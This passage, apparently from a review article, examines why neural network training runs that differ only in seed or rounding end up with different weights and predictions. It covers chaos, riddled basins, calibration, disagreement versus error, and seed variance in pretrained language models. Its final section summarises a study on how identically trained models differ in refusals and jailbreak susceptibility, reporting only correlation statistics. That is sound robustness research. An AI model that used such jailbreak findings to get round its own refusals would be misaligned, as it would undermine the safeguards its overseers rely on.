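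They counted a starting point as sensitive only if its exponent exceeded 0.05. This threshold is reasonable for excluding noise over a few dozen steps, but it also excludes slow growth that would matter in a longer run. The growth of 1% per step in the earlier example corresponds to an exponent of about 0.01. So the absence of sensitive starting points at small learning rates does not show that a long run at those rates would be insensitive.

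In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) reduced the training path of the same MNIST network from about 50,000 dimensions to one number per epoch. They measured the distance between the weights at every pair of epochs, then placed the epochs on a line to preserve those distances as closely as possible. Exponents computed from the positions on this line closely matched those computed from all the weights.

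At a learning rate of 10, they estimated how long two nearly identical runs stay correlated. In their worked examples, the accuracy curves lost their correlation after about 20 epochs, and the gap on the line stopped growing after 24. Across starting points, the two estimates of this time correlated at 0.69.

For each learning rate, they also compared where one run and 25 nudged copies ended. The end positions stayed within a narrow range below a rate of about 7.5 and spread out widely above it. The chaotic phase therefore left lasting differences in the weights, as it does in the double well. The researchers interpret the end positions as separate minima of the loss, but each position was an average over the last 50 steps at a constant learning rate, and they did not measure barriers between them. The spread could also come from different points in one wide region of good solutions, and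 it doesn't show that the networks gave different answers.

### What an exponent means when training stops

A Lyapunov exponent in the strict sense is an average over infinitely many steps, but training ends, usually after the learning rate has fallen close to zero. Suppose a gap grows at a rate of 0.68 for 30 steps and then stays constant. The average rate depends entirely on how long we keep counting:

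| Steps counted | Average exponent | Total growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.68 | about 700 million times |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | about 700 million times |
| 25,000 | 0.0008 | about 700 million times |

The exponent over infinitely many steps is zero, even though the run was extremely sensitive to its starting weights. A falling learning rate has the same effect, because it brings the multiplier $1-\eta\lambda$ close to 1 in every direction, so later steps contribute almost nothing to the average. If the learning rate falls to zero and the curvature stays bounded, the strict exponent can't be positive, whatever happened earlier in training.

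A positive exponent over a short time can also occur without chaos. The double well is not chaotic at a learning rate of 0.5, but two runs that start on opposite sides of its ridge, at $10^{-6}$ and $-10^{-6}$, move apart. The gap between them grows by half at each step, which gives an exponent of about 0.41 for roughly 30 steps. Almost any other pair of close starting points lies on one side of the ridge and converges to the same minimum.

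Measurements from many starting points are therefore more convincing than one pair of runs, which might happen to start on a ridge. At learning rates near 7.5, Jiménez-González and colleagues found that small differences grew exponentially around nearly all of their 50 starting points. They call this transient chaos, meaning motion that is chaotic for a limited time before it settles. A finite-time exponent cannot establish more than this about a run that ends. Ordinary training with batches and a falling learning rate is highly sensitive at the start, but nobody has shown that it goes through the same kind of chaotic phase.

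For predicting the finished network, the total growth and its timing matter more than whether the system meets the definition of chaos.

### Basins with holes everywhere

Even a precisely measured Lyapunov exponent doesn't determine how the basins, the sets of starting points that lead to each solution, are arranged. If each basin is a solid region, a small change to the starting point can lead to a different solution only near a border. According to Ly and Gong, some basins are riddled, which means that points arbitrarily close to any point in the basin lead to a different solution.

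Their four-weight network shows how this can happen. It has two hidden units, each with one incoming and one outgoing weight, and trains on eight random data points with full batches. If both units start with identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical, and if they start with exactly opposite weights, they stay opposite. Each condition defines a plane in the four-dimensional weight space, and most runs approach one of these two planes, so training has two main outcomes.

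At a large enough learning rate, a run that has reached the plane of identical units keeps moving chaotically within it. Ly and Gong measured four Lyapunov exponents at a learning rate of 2.5 in the first version of their study, *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025). The two along the plane were 0.156 and 0.026, so small gaps between runs within it grow. The two across it were −0.065 and −0.205, so on average the plane attracts nearby runs.

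In the weaker of the two directions across the plane, the average exponent was −0.065, but the run still moved away from the plane during 25.3% of 32-step stretches, 9.4% of 128-step stretches and 0.8% of 512-step stretches. If such a stretch lasts long enough, the run can leave the plane and end on the other one, or its weights can grow without limit. Chaotic motion repeatedly brings the run close to places where this happens. The basin is therefore full of holes, with some starting points leading away from the plane however closely one looks.

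The exponent $\phi$ from the previous section, called the uncertainty exponent, determines how much more precision helps in such a basin. Halving the share of nudged pairs that end differently requires a nudge $2^{1/\phi}$ times smaller:

| Uncertainty exponent | How much smaller the nudge must be to halve the share |
|---|---|
| 1 (a smooth border) | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.08 (current version of the study) | about 5,800 times |
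| 0.0126 (first version) | almost $10^{24}$ times |
| 0 | no reduction is enough |

Ly and Gong later retitled the study and revised the exponent from 0.0126 to 0.08, which changes how much extra precision would help. Moving from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers makes the smallest possible change about 500 million times smaller. This would reduce the share of uncertain pairs by only about 20% with an exponent of 0.0126, but by about 80% with 0.08. Even with the higher exponent, more precision helps far less than it would with a smooth border.

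The holes depend on the learning rate. In the same four-weight network, Ly and Gong found none at a rate of 0.1, a mixture of solid and riddled regions at 1, and fully riddled basins at 2.7. Networks with symmetries therefore don't necessarily have riddled basins.

### Why riddling needs both explanations

Riddled basins need both amplification and more than one solution. Without amplification, nothing would carry a run away from the plane it was approaching. Each basin could then have a solid interior and a simple border, as the double well has at a learning rate of 0.5, and a precise enough starting point would determine the outcome. If there were only one solution, a run that left the plane would have nowhere else to end. It would return, as runs on the cubic loss do when the learning rate falls, so the basin would have no holes.

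Ly and Gong can't check these conditions directly in a large network, because they would have to find every plane like the ones above and then train tens of thousands of networks to map the basins around them. They had already limited their 12-layer image classifier to 12,036 weights as a compromise. For larger networks they propose a simpler test that uses only the networks' answers. They call training riddling-like if nudged pairs disagree substantially and smaller nudges do not reduce the disagreement.

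The image classifier passed this test even when all its training labels were correct. At a learning rate of 0.1, nudged pairs disagreed on about 3.5% of inputs, and this changed little as the nudge shrank by a factor of a million. At a rate of 0.001, they disagreed on about 0.4%. When the team fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, disagreement averaged 27% at a learning rate that worked well and 0.1% at one 500 times smaller.

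The BERT figure is surprisingly large. Two networks can't disagree on more reviews than they get wrong between them, so these networks must have got at least 13.5% of the reviews wrong on average. Some of the runs may have failed outright, which would raise the average disagreement even if most pairs disagreed less. The fact that disagreement doesn't fall as the nudges shrink still shows extreme sensitivity, but as in the double well, it does not prove that the basins are riddled.

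Ly and Gong also say that riddling would explain why training never becomes completely insensitive to small changes, since there would be holes in the basin close to a run even near its end. They cite Summers and Dinneen for this lasting sensitivity, but in that experiment the noise continued until training stopped, and continuing noise can keep two runs apart in an ordinary basin too. A single nudge late in training is a better test, and Altintas and colleagues found that it rarely produced a barrier. This doesn't rule out riddling, because Ly and Gong compare which units become inactive, and two networks could have different inactive units without a barrier between them.

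Comparing two networks with different symmetries would distinguish riddling from amplification alone more clearly. Suppose both are equally close to the edge of stability, so small gaps grow just as fast in each, but their symmetries give them different sets of competing outcomes. If amplification were enough to explain the variation, their runs should be about equally hard to reproduce. On Ly and Gong's account, the network with fewer competing outcomes could be easier to reproduce.

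## Whether runs learn different functions, and on which inputs

Two runs can produce networks with very different weights that compute the same function. The distance or loss barrier between two networks' weights therefore doesn't show how much their outputs differ, or on which inputs.

### Different weights, same answers

Reordering the hidden units in a layer changes a network's weights but none of its answers. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

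$$f(x) = 2\max(0, x) + 3\max(0, -x)$$

The first unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the second has −1 and 3. With the incoming weights listed first, the network's weights are (1, −1, 2, 3). Swapping the units gives (−1, 1, 3, 2), which produces the same output because it adds the same two terms in the other order. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 64 units can be ordered in about $1.3\times10^{89}$ ways without changing the function.

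Averaging the two lists gives (0, 0, 2.5, 2.5), a network that outputs 0 for every input, although both original networks output 2 for the input 1. A straight line between two networks that compute the same function can therefore cross a loss barrier, the problem Altintas and colleagues checked for.

If two networks give different answers to an input, however, reordering can't be the reason. They have learned different functions.

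### An early comparison of functions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the predictions of different runs as well as their weights. They wanted to explain why a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, worked better than methods that produce many variants of one trained network.

In one study, researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and saved snapshots during each run. The final weights of separate runs were nearly at right angles to each other. This is weak evidence that the runs learned different functions, because two long lists of unrelated random numbers are almost always nearly at right angles too. The predictions are better evidence, since snapshots from one run mostly gave the same labels, while networks from separate runs disagreed much more.

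The researchers also made variants of a finished network, for example by moving its weights in random directions or applying dropout. Some variants had weights far from the original's but gave similar answers. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, predictions also differed more between separate runs than between snapshots of one run. The average divergence between predicted probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.384 for separate runs and 0.153 for snapshots.

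A recent review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still explains deep ensembles this way, and describes the solutions from different seeds as separated by high-loss barriers. The loss does rise along straight lines between solutions, but Fort and colleagues also joined pairs of them by curved paths along which the loss stayed low while the predictions changed. So the good solutions may form one connected region that contains many different functions, like the line of solutions in the two-weight model.

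### How mistakes vary over 60,000 runs

To find out how the differences are distributed over images, one needs many more runs. Jordan made 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs not only at full length but also at each of several shorter lengths. The table gives standard deviations over runs, in percentage points:

| Training length | Test-set accuracy | Prediction if errors are independent | Estimated true accuracy |
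|---|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.033 |

After 4 epochs, some networks really were better than others, and runs that did well on one half of the test set tended to do well on the other half. After 64 epochs, this correlation had almost disappeared, and the run that scored highest on the first half was no better than average on the second.

"Independent" here means that, over repeated runs, knowing that a run gets one image wrong barely helps predict whether the same run gets another wrong. Different networks' mistakes are still related, because some images are hard for nearly every run. Two networks with 90% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would disagree on about 19% of images in a ten-class task, according to a formula that Fort and colleagues derive. Summers and Dinneen's networks were about that accurate but disagreed on only 10.7%.

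Jordan tested whether a run's chance of getting one test image right was independent of whether it got another right, for all of the nearly 50 million pairs of images in the test set. For each pair, he compared how often runs got both images right with the product of the rates for each image alone. The two figures differed by more than two percentage points for only five pairs.

This check would miss a weak correlation spread over all the pairs. The distribution-wise variance equals the average covariance between the errors on two randomly chosen examples. An average covariance of 0.0001 would be too small to detect in any single pair, but it would give true accuracy a standard deviation of one percentage point. The estimated standard deviation for the fully trained networks is 0.033 points, which rules out an average covariance that large.

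### Why the spread has the size it has

Jordan also proved that the test-set variance follows from a property called class-wise calibration. A training procedure has this property if the share of runs that choose a class matches how often that class is correct. For example, among images that 30% of runs label "cat", 30% should be cats.

Consider ten such images in a task with two classes, cat and dog. Three are cats, and 70% of runs get each of them wrong. Seven are dogs, and 30% of runs get each of those wrong. The average error is

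$$\frac{3\times0.7 + 7\times0.3}{10} = 0.42$$

For any one of these images, the outcome over runs is a coin flip with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, so its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, half the average error. The same holds for every group. Write $q$ for the share of runs that choose "cat". A fraction $q$ of the group are cats, which a share $1-q$ of runs get wrong, and the other $1-q$ are dogs, which a share $q$ of runs get wrong:

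$$\text{error} = q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q), \qquad \text{variance per image} = q(1-q)$$

Averaging over all the groups, the variance per image is half the error rate. If errors on different images are independent, averaging over $n$ images divides the variance by $n$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{test-set accuracy}) \approx \frac{\text{error}}{2n}$$

The exact result has a second term, $(1-1/n)$ times the distribution-wise variance, which is small after full training. For an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test examples, the formula gives

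$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.0016$$

or about 0.16 percentage points. Two seeds would often differ by 0.2 points on this test even if their networks were equally good.

Most images are easy, and predictions on them hardly vary between runs. A common shortcut treats every image as equally likely to be wrong, so it overestimates the variance as $0.05\times0.95/n$ and the spread as 0.22 points.

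To test the formula, Jordan turned CIFAR-10 into 511 two-class tasks by dividing its ten classes into two groups in every possible way. The predictions accounted for 99.6% of the variation in spread between the tasks. For more than two classes, he proves only a lower limit on the variance, equal to the error rate divided by the product of $n$ and the number of classes. For his ten-class runs, which had an error rate of 5.58%, that limit corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. The two-class formula would give 0.17, and the measured value was 0.149.

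### Disagreement is roughly equal to error

The calibration property comes from *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), in which Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that two networks trained on the same data with different seeds disagree on about as many test inputs as either gets wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal had found the same in 2020 for networks trained on separate data sets, which one would expect to disagree more.

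The rate at which two networks disagree need not equal their error rate. Two networks that each get 5% of inputs wrong could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 10% of inputs.

Calibration explains why the disagreement rate matches the average error rate. In the group of ten images, three cats and seven dogs, a run answers "cat" on any image with probability 0.3, so two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The error rate is 70% on the cats and 30% on the dogs, which also averages to 42%. The two rates are equal only for the group as a whole, since the disagreement rate is 42% on cats and dogs alike.

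When the runs are calibrated, the error rate is therefore the limit on how much they disagree. Amplification alone could not explain this limit. Summers and Dinneen's main network fits this, with an error rate of about 10% and disagreement of 10.7%. Jordan's long runs also fit, with 5.19% disagreement between seeds.

### Where the match breaks down

Disagreement only reveals mistakes that some runs make and others avoid. If every run makes the same mistake, the runs agree and the mistake goes unnoticed. Jiang and colleagues found cases where this matters a great deal:

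| Training data | Test data | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 images | CIFAR-10 | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 images | CIFAR-100 | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Photographs | photographs | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Cartoons | paintings and other art | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Photographs | cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

The first two rows compare runs that differ only in their starting weights. The other rows use networks pretrained on ImageNet and come from PACS, a dataset showing the same seven kinds of object in four styles.

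The networks trained on photographs got two thirds of the cartoons wrong but agreed with each other on 79% of them. They can have agreed on the correct answer for at most 33% of the cartoons, so they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 46%. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, this is mainly a structural failure, because training on photographs favours clues that don't work for cartoons, whatever the seed. The shared pretraining may add to the agreement, but networks trained from scratch also disagreed much less often than they were wrong, with 73% error and 44% disagreement.

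Jordan's regularised linear model is a more extreme case. Its runs almost never disagree, although a linear model gets many CIFAR-10 images wrong. Disagreement can therefore match error only if runs can reach several solutions.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that using disagreement between runs to estimate the error rate on new data without labels is circular. The estimate is reliable only if the runs are calibrated on the new data, and checking that requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration became worse as they included images with more disagreement. Calibration was even worse on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object.

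In the same experiment, though, error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between them stayed nearly constant as calibration worsened. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the theory doesn't fully explain the observed relationship. Jiang and colleagues show that disagreement can equal error without calibration if overestimates and underestimates cancel.

### When some seeds really are better

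Jordan found several situations in which seeds differ in true accuracy. Short training is one, as the 4-epoch runs show.

Fine-tuning BERT-Large, the larger of the two language models mentioned earlier, is another case. With only 3,668 training examples, its test accuracy varied by more than 15 points between runs. Keeping the best 15% of runs on a validation set finds better BERT-Large networks, but for the smaller BERT-Base, the runs kept this way beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points.

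Large learning rates can also cause runs with different seeds to differ. On CIFAR-10, a learning rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the lowest variance. Doubling the rate raised the spread in test-set accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but it increased the estimated variance of true accuracy fivefold.

In all of these cases, the runs differ in quality on the kind of data they were trained on. This is not underspecification as D'Amour and colleagues define it, because they apply the term to predictors with equally good scores. Some runs have probably not reached a good solution. Jordan cites an earlier study by Mosbach and colleagues that supports this explanation. It suggests that a gentler start and longer training at a lower learning rate reduce the instability of BERT-Large.

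Shifted test data are different, because there the runs are equally good on the original task. Jordan trained 1,000 18-layer ResNets on ImageNet, with an average accuracy of 71.0%, and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on five kinds of image:

| Test images | Standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs chosen to match the original | 0.071 |
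| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 |

An average batch of 50 runs would include two networks whose scores on the drawings differ by more than a point. The estimate already excludes noise from the finite test set, so this spread can't arise just because harder images make individual answers less certain. The estimate complements the stress tests described earlier, many of which used too few runs to separate real differences from sampling noise.

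Runs that were more accurate on the drawings also tended to be more accurate on ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like images, but accuracy on one explained only 14% of the variation in the other. Accuracy on the drawings had no detectable relation to accuracy on ObjectNet. So the runs differ in particular skills, such as recognising outlines, that ordinary photographs barely test.

Jordan says the reason for the extra variance is unknown, but points to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024). In a simple logistic regression, they found that predictions on inputs outside the range of the training data depend more on the starting weights. The two-weight model behaves the same way on the input (1, −1). The ImageNet results are consistent with this theory, but they don't show that the same mechanism causes the spread in a deep network.

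### What each explanation predicts

If underspecification is the cause, runs should differ mainly on borderline inputs and on inputs unlike the training data. The ImageNet runs fit this pattern, since their accuracy varies little on new photographs and much more on drawings.

Chaotic dynamics predict that runs will diverge, but not on which inputs. Two runs whose weights have completely diverged could still agree on every clear picture of a cat. For calibrated runs that are equally good, the formula for test-set variance includes only the error rate and the size of the test set, not how quickly small differences between runs grew during training.

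However, underspecification does not predict calibration, because its definition covers which predictors a pipeline can return but not how often it returns each one. It does not imply that 30% of runs will answer "cat" on a group of images of which 30% are cats. Jiang and colleagues observe that this is roughly true but do not prove why. Following Allen-Zhu and Li, they suggest that an image may contain several useful clues and that different starting weights lead networks to learn different ones.

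That suggestion doesn't explain why changing only the order of the data produces nearly the same calibration as changing only the starting weights. The nudge experiments suggest that training amplifies any difference until the starting point hardly matters. If so, every source of randomness should spread runs over the solutions in the same proportions. Chaos may therefore help explain why the source of randomness makes so little difference, while the data determine which answers vary.

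The near-independence of errors also limits the possible set of solutions. Suppose training had two outcomes, as in the double well, and half the runs got one group of 250 images wrong while the other half got a different 250 wrong. All runs would be equally accurate, so the variance of true accuracy would be zero. But the errors within each group would always occur together. For two images from the same group, half the runs would get both right, compared with 25% if the errors were independent. Jordan checked all the pairs and found only five that deviated from independence by even two percentage points, whereas two such outcomes would have produced tens of thousands.

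Fully trained CIFAR-10 networks therefore don't fall into a few types with their own sets of mistakes. Changing the seed seems to change the answers on many borderline images independently of one another. If the runs end in separate basins, there must be very many basins, or the basin must have little effect on which test images a network gets wrong. On shifted data, the answers on many images do vary together, since otherwise true accuracy would hardly change from run to run.

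### Whether the variance is harmless for a single input

Jordan's results are reassuring for anyone who cares only about average accuracy, because with standard training and ordinary test data, one run is about as good as another.

These results are less reassuring for the person whose case a network decides. A hospital might test for a disease with a network that is wrong for 5% of patients. If the hospital retrains it with a new seed and the runs are calibrated, about 500 of 10,000 patients would get a different answer. The total number of mistakes would typically change by only about 20, because nearly as many patients would go from a wrong answer to a right one as the reverse. Average accuracy therefore doesn't show that those 500 answers depended on an arbitrary choice of seed.

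For some inputs, whether a network is right depends largely on the seed. Jordan's networks had 94% accuracy overall, but only 36.2% of them classified one particular CIFAR-10 image correctly.

Averaging over many runs makes the answer less arbitrary, but not always correct. Suppose each patient in a group is classified as sick by 30% of runs, and 30% of the patients are actually sick. A majority vote would classify them all as healthy and be wrong for 30% of the group, compared with 42% for a single run. But it would miss every sick patient, while a single run would find about 30% of them.

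It may be more useful to record where the runs disagree and have a doctor look at those cases. This requires enough runs to reveal the disagreement. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, five networks is a common number for an ensemble. If 30% of all possible runs would call a patient sick, five runs would all give the same answer about 17% of the time, making an uncertain case look certain.

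A single network's confidence is not a reliable substitute for comparing several runs. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) trained a small network 100 times to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. The sign of the difference between the network's two outputs determines the label, and the size of the difference measures confidence. Two of the trained networks had similar accuracy and similar disagreement with the average of the other runs, but one was unsure about noticeably more images. A hospital that referred every low-confidence case to a doctor would refer more patients if it used that network. Confidence kept moving closer to the average of the runs after accuracy had stopped improving much, so longer training may help. The example comes from one small network and an easy task.

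Even many runs can agree on a wrong answer when the inputs differ from the training data. The networks trained on photographs made the same mistake on nearly half the cartoons. A doctor who checked only the cases where such networks disagreed would miss mistakes of this kind.

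## What repeated runs of language models show

Researchers can train a small image classifier thousands of times, but pretraining even a modest language model takes billions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Most studies therefore compare three to ten runs of each model. That is enough to reveal large effects, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much the results vary between runs.

### How much the scores vary

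Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion weights each on 210 billion tokens. All ten received the same data in the same order, and only the seed for the starting weights differed. These are some of the results at the end of training:

| Test | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation over seeds (points) | Usual 95% margin for one model (points) |
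|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 | 1.99 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 3.98 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 8.30 |

The margin allows for chance in which questions are on the test. All ten models answered the same questions, so their scores don't differ for that reason, and the spread across seeds is much smaller than the margin.

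The spread is so small that the models must share many of their mistakes. PIQA has two options per question, so the formula for calibrated runs from the previous section applies. With an error rate of 23.1%, it gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.231}{2\times1838}} \approx 0.0079$$

or 0.79 points, twice the measured value. If mistakes on different questions are independent, a spread of 0.39 points means that two runs disagree on only about 6% of the questions, although each gets 23% wrong. Ten runs can't determine the spread precisely, but even a true value 1.8 times as large would imply only 18% disagreement. As with the classifiers that mislabelled cartoons, disagreement between these runs would underestimate their error.

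The seed can matter more in smaller models. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens eight times, each with a different seed. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 points on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. They varied by 8 and 9 points on two tests of finding information in a document. Substantial variation remained when he fixed the order of the data and changed only the starting weights.

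If those figures are gaps between the best and worst of eight runs, the standard deviations are about a third as large, or roughly 1.4 points for a 4-point gap. HellaSwag scores were relatively stable here too, which suggests that the spread depends on the test as well as the model.

Differences of this size can reverse the conclusion of an experiment. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) studies whether training on an artificial language first helps a model learn a natural one. It reports three runs of each setup, and in some setups the extra stage helped in one run and hurt in another. Large enough effects are still detectable. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text by pretraining a 400-million-weight model with five seeds on each version. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and the worst run on the higher-scoring version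 beat the best run on the other.

### Similar scores, different answers

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared seeds in more detail in *PolyPythias*. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, adding nine new runs of each size to one that already existed. The seed changed the starting weights, the data order, and how the software joined documents into training sequences, so no two runs of a model used quite the same sequences.

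For a given size, accuracy was similar in nearly all the runs. The individual answers were less similar. To measure this, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two sets of answers for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions on which two models agree, and $c$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa between seeds rose to about 0.7 early in training, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. On a test with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models agree on 62.5% of questions.

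Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurred because all the models at first chose the same wrong answers, so it probably doesn't mean that the runs had learned the same things. After step 10,000, the runs were settling on different answers. Each run's answers kept moving closer to its own final answers, but not closer to the other runs' answers.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read information such as parts of speech from the models' internal values, and this information developed in much the same way whatever the seed. But measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds. D'Amour and colleagues interpreted a similar spread in BERT as underspecification, while van der Wal and colleagues think their own result mainly reflects small and unreliable tests.

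### Two runs that went wrong

Two of the 50 runs ended with unusually low accuracy for their size. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million weights, and both had sudden spikes in the loss during training.

To find out when the two runs went wrong, the researchers described each saved copy of a model by statistics of its weights, such as their overall size and spread. A statistical model then sorted the copies into five states. The normal runs passed through these states in order. Long before their accuracy fell, the two failed runs entered one state too early and then missed the usual transition to the next. However, this did not provide a useful early warning, because reliably predicting a run's final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

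Like the poor runs of BERT-Large, these failures are not underspecification in the strict sense. They also don't demonstrate chaos, because a new seed changes the weights and the data a great deal. To find out whether a tiny change could have prevented the spikes, researchers would have to repeat a failed run with only tiny changes.

### Comparing predictions token by token

Multiple-choice answers hide much of what a language model computes, because it gives a probability to every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these probabilities directly. They used five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of runs:

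$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_s p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $s$, and $p$ and $p'$ are the two models' probabilities. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The models' top answers agree, but the divergence is 0.31.

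Averaged over 4,662 tokens of English text, the divergence went through four phases:

| Training steps | The models' predictions | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | nearly equal probabilities for all tokens | almost constant |
| 16 to 256 | close to each token's overall frequency, whatever the context | falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | begin to depend on the context | rises sharply |
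| after 2,000 | continue to improve | falls slowly in larger models, changes little in the smallest |

The second phase shows that the data can bring runs together. The models start with unrelated weights, but they all learn the same token frequencies from the training text. They diverge when they begin to use context, which they can do in many ways.

The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the models became more accurate while growing less alike. This is possible because two runs can approach the same target from different sides. If the correct value is 0 and both runs start at 10, one could move to 4 and the other to −4. Both would be closer to the correct value, but the gap between them would have grown from 0 to 8.

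In the fourth phase, runs of the larger models slowly moved closer together again, so they did not simply separate and stay apart. Runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. The largest models had only 410 million weights, and one of the five seeds was among the two that failed at that size. That failure probably makes the runs at that size look more different than they usually would.

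Fehlauer and colleagues note that the fourth phase starts when the models develop induction heads, parts of the network that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They suggest that induction heads make training more stable. Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which rises until about step 2,000 and then falls. A falling learning rate can bring separated runs together, as it did with the cubic loss. The researchers warn that the rising learning rate early in training may have affected the phases. Repeating the runs with a constant learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

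The same broad pattern appeared when the models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In a set of BERT models, the researchers could observe only the last two phases because no copies from early in training were available. Kappa in PolyPythias stayed level during the fourth phase. This need not conflict with the falling divergence, because two models' probabilities can move closer without changing which answer either prefers.

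### Frequent and rare words

Similarity between runs varied widely around the average, depending on the word. Predictions of frequent tokens remained fairly similar across seeds after the models began to use context. For infrequent tokens, the runs ended further apart than they had been before training, when every run gave all tokens nearly equal probabilities. Predictions were also more similar for function words, such as "the" and "she", than for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Since function words are usually frequent, the researchers analysed frequency and word type together, and the main results held.

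The runs agreed best on tokens that the finished models predicted almost with certainty. But among tokens the models gave a probability below one half, the runs diverged about as much on those under 0.4% as on those just below one half, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

The extra variation on rare words fits underspecification, because the training text contains less evidence about them, just as the speech recognisers' recordings contained little evidence about some accents. But the models may not have finished learning the rare words, in which case the data could determine a single answer that the runs had not yet reached.

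### Pretraining again from the same seed

Chang, Kuo and colleagues measured how much two runs differ when they share a seed, which none of the comparisons above does. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a preprint from October 2026, they took a publicly released model with 1 billion weights and pretrained it twice more from its own seed. They report that the starting weights matched the original's bit for bit and that the data came in the same order. They did not make the GPU calculations repeatable, so the two reruns could differ from each other only through rounding, and from the original also through hardware and software.

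In a short test, the weights of same-seed runs differed after the first step. The researchers suspect the backward pass of attention, the operation that Thinking Machines singled out as not repeating exactly, but they did not isolate the cause. After 2,500 of 69,369 steps, the distance between the reruns' weights and the original's was about 85% of the distance between the original's and those of a run with a different seed. By the end, it was 94%.

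This distance is hard to explain without amplification. A different data order gives the two runs different batches at every step, which changes their updates far more than rounding does. If training merely added up these differences, rounding would leave the runs much closer together than a new seed would. But the distances don't show whether the early growth was exponential.

The loss barely reflected this separation. After step 10,000, the reruns' loss on held-out text stayed within 0.011 of the average of three released runs, which varied by up to 0.008. Similar losses are therefore weak evidence that two runs produced similar networks. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a study of a new optimiser, repeats several pretraining runs with the same seed and reports loss differences of at most 0.0029. This supports the study's comparison of optimisers, but the networks may still have differed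 a great deal.

Chang and colleagues then tested whether the reruns behaved differently. They gave every pretrained model the same further training, including training to refuse some requests, with four seeds for the order of the examples. Each finished model answered each prompt in a fixed set 20 times, and the researchers recorded how often it refused. They then correlated these refusal rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

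| What the two models had in common | Correlation of refusal rates |
|---|---|
| the same pretrained model, then separate further training | 0.985 |
| the same pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| the same pretraining data, with different seeds | 0.814 |

Compared with sharing a pretrained model, pretraining again lowered the correlation by 0.171 with a new seed and by 0.141, or 82% as much, with the same seed. The correlation between the two same-seed reruns, which shared their hardware and software, was 0.851, so rounding alone produced nearly four fifths of the drop seen with a new seed. This result is expected if training amplifies small differences, and it resembles the effect of one-bit changes in image classifiers.

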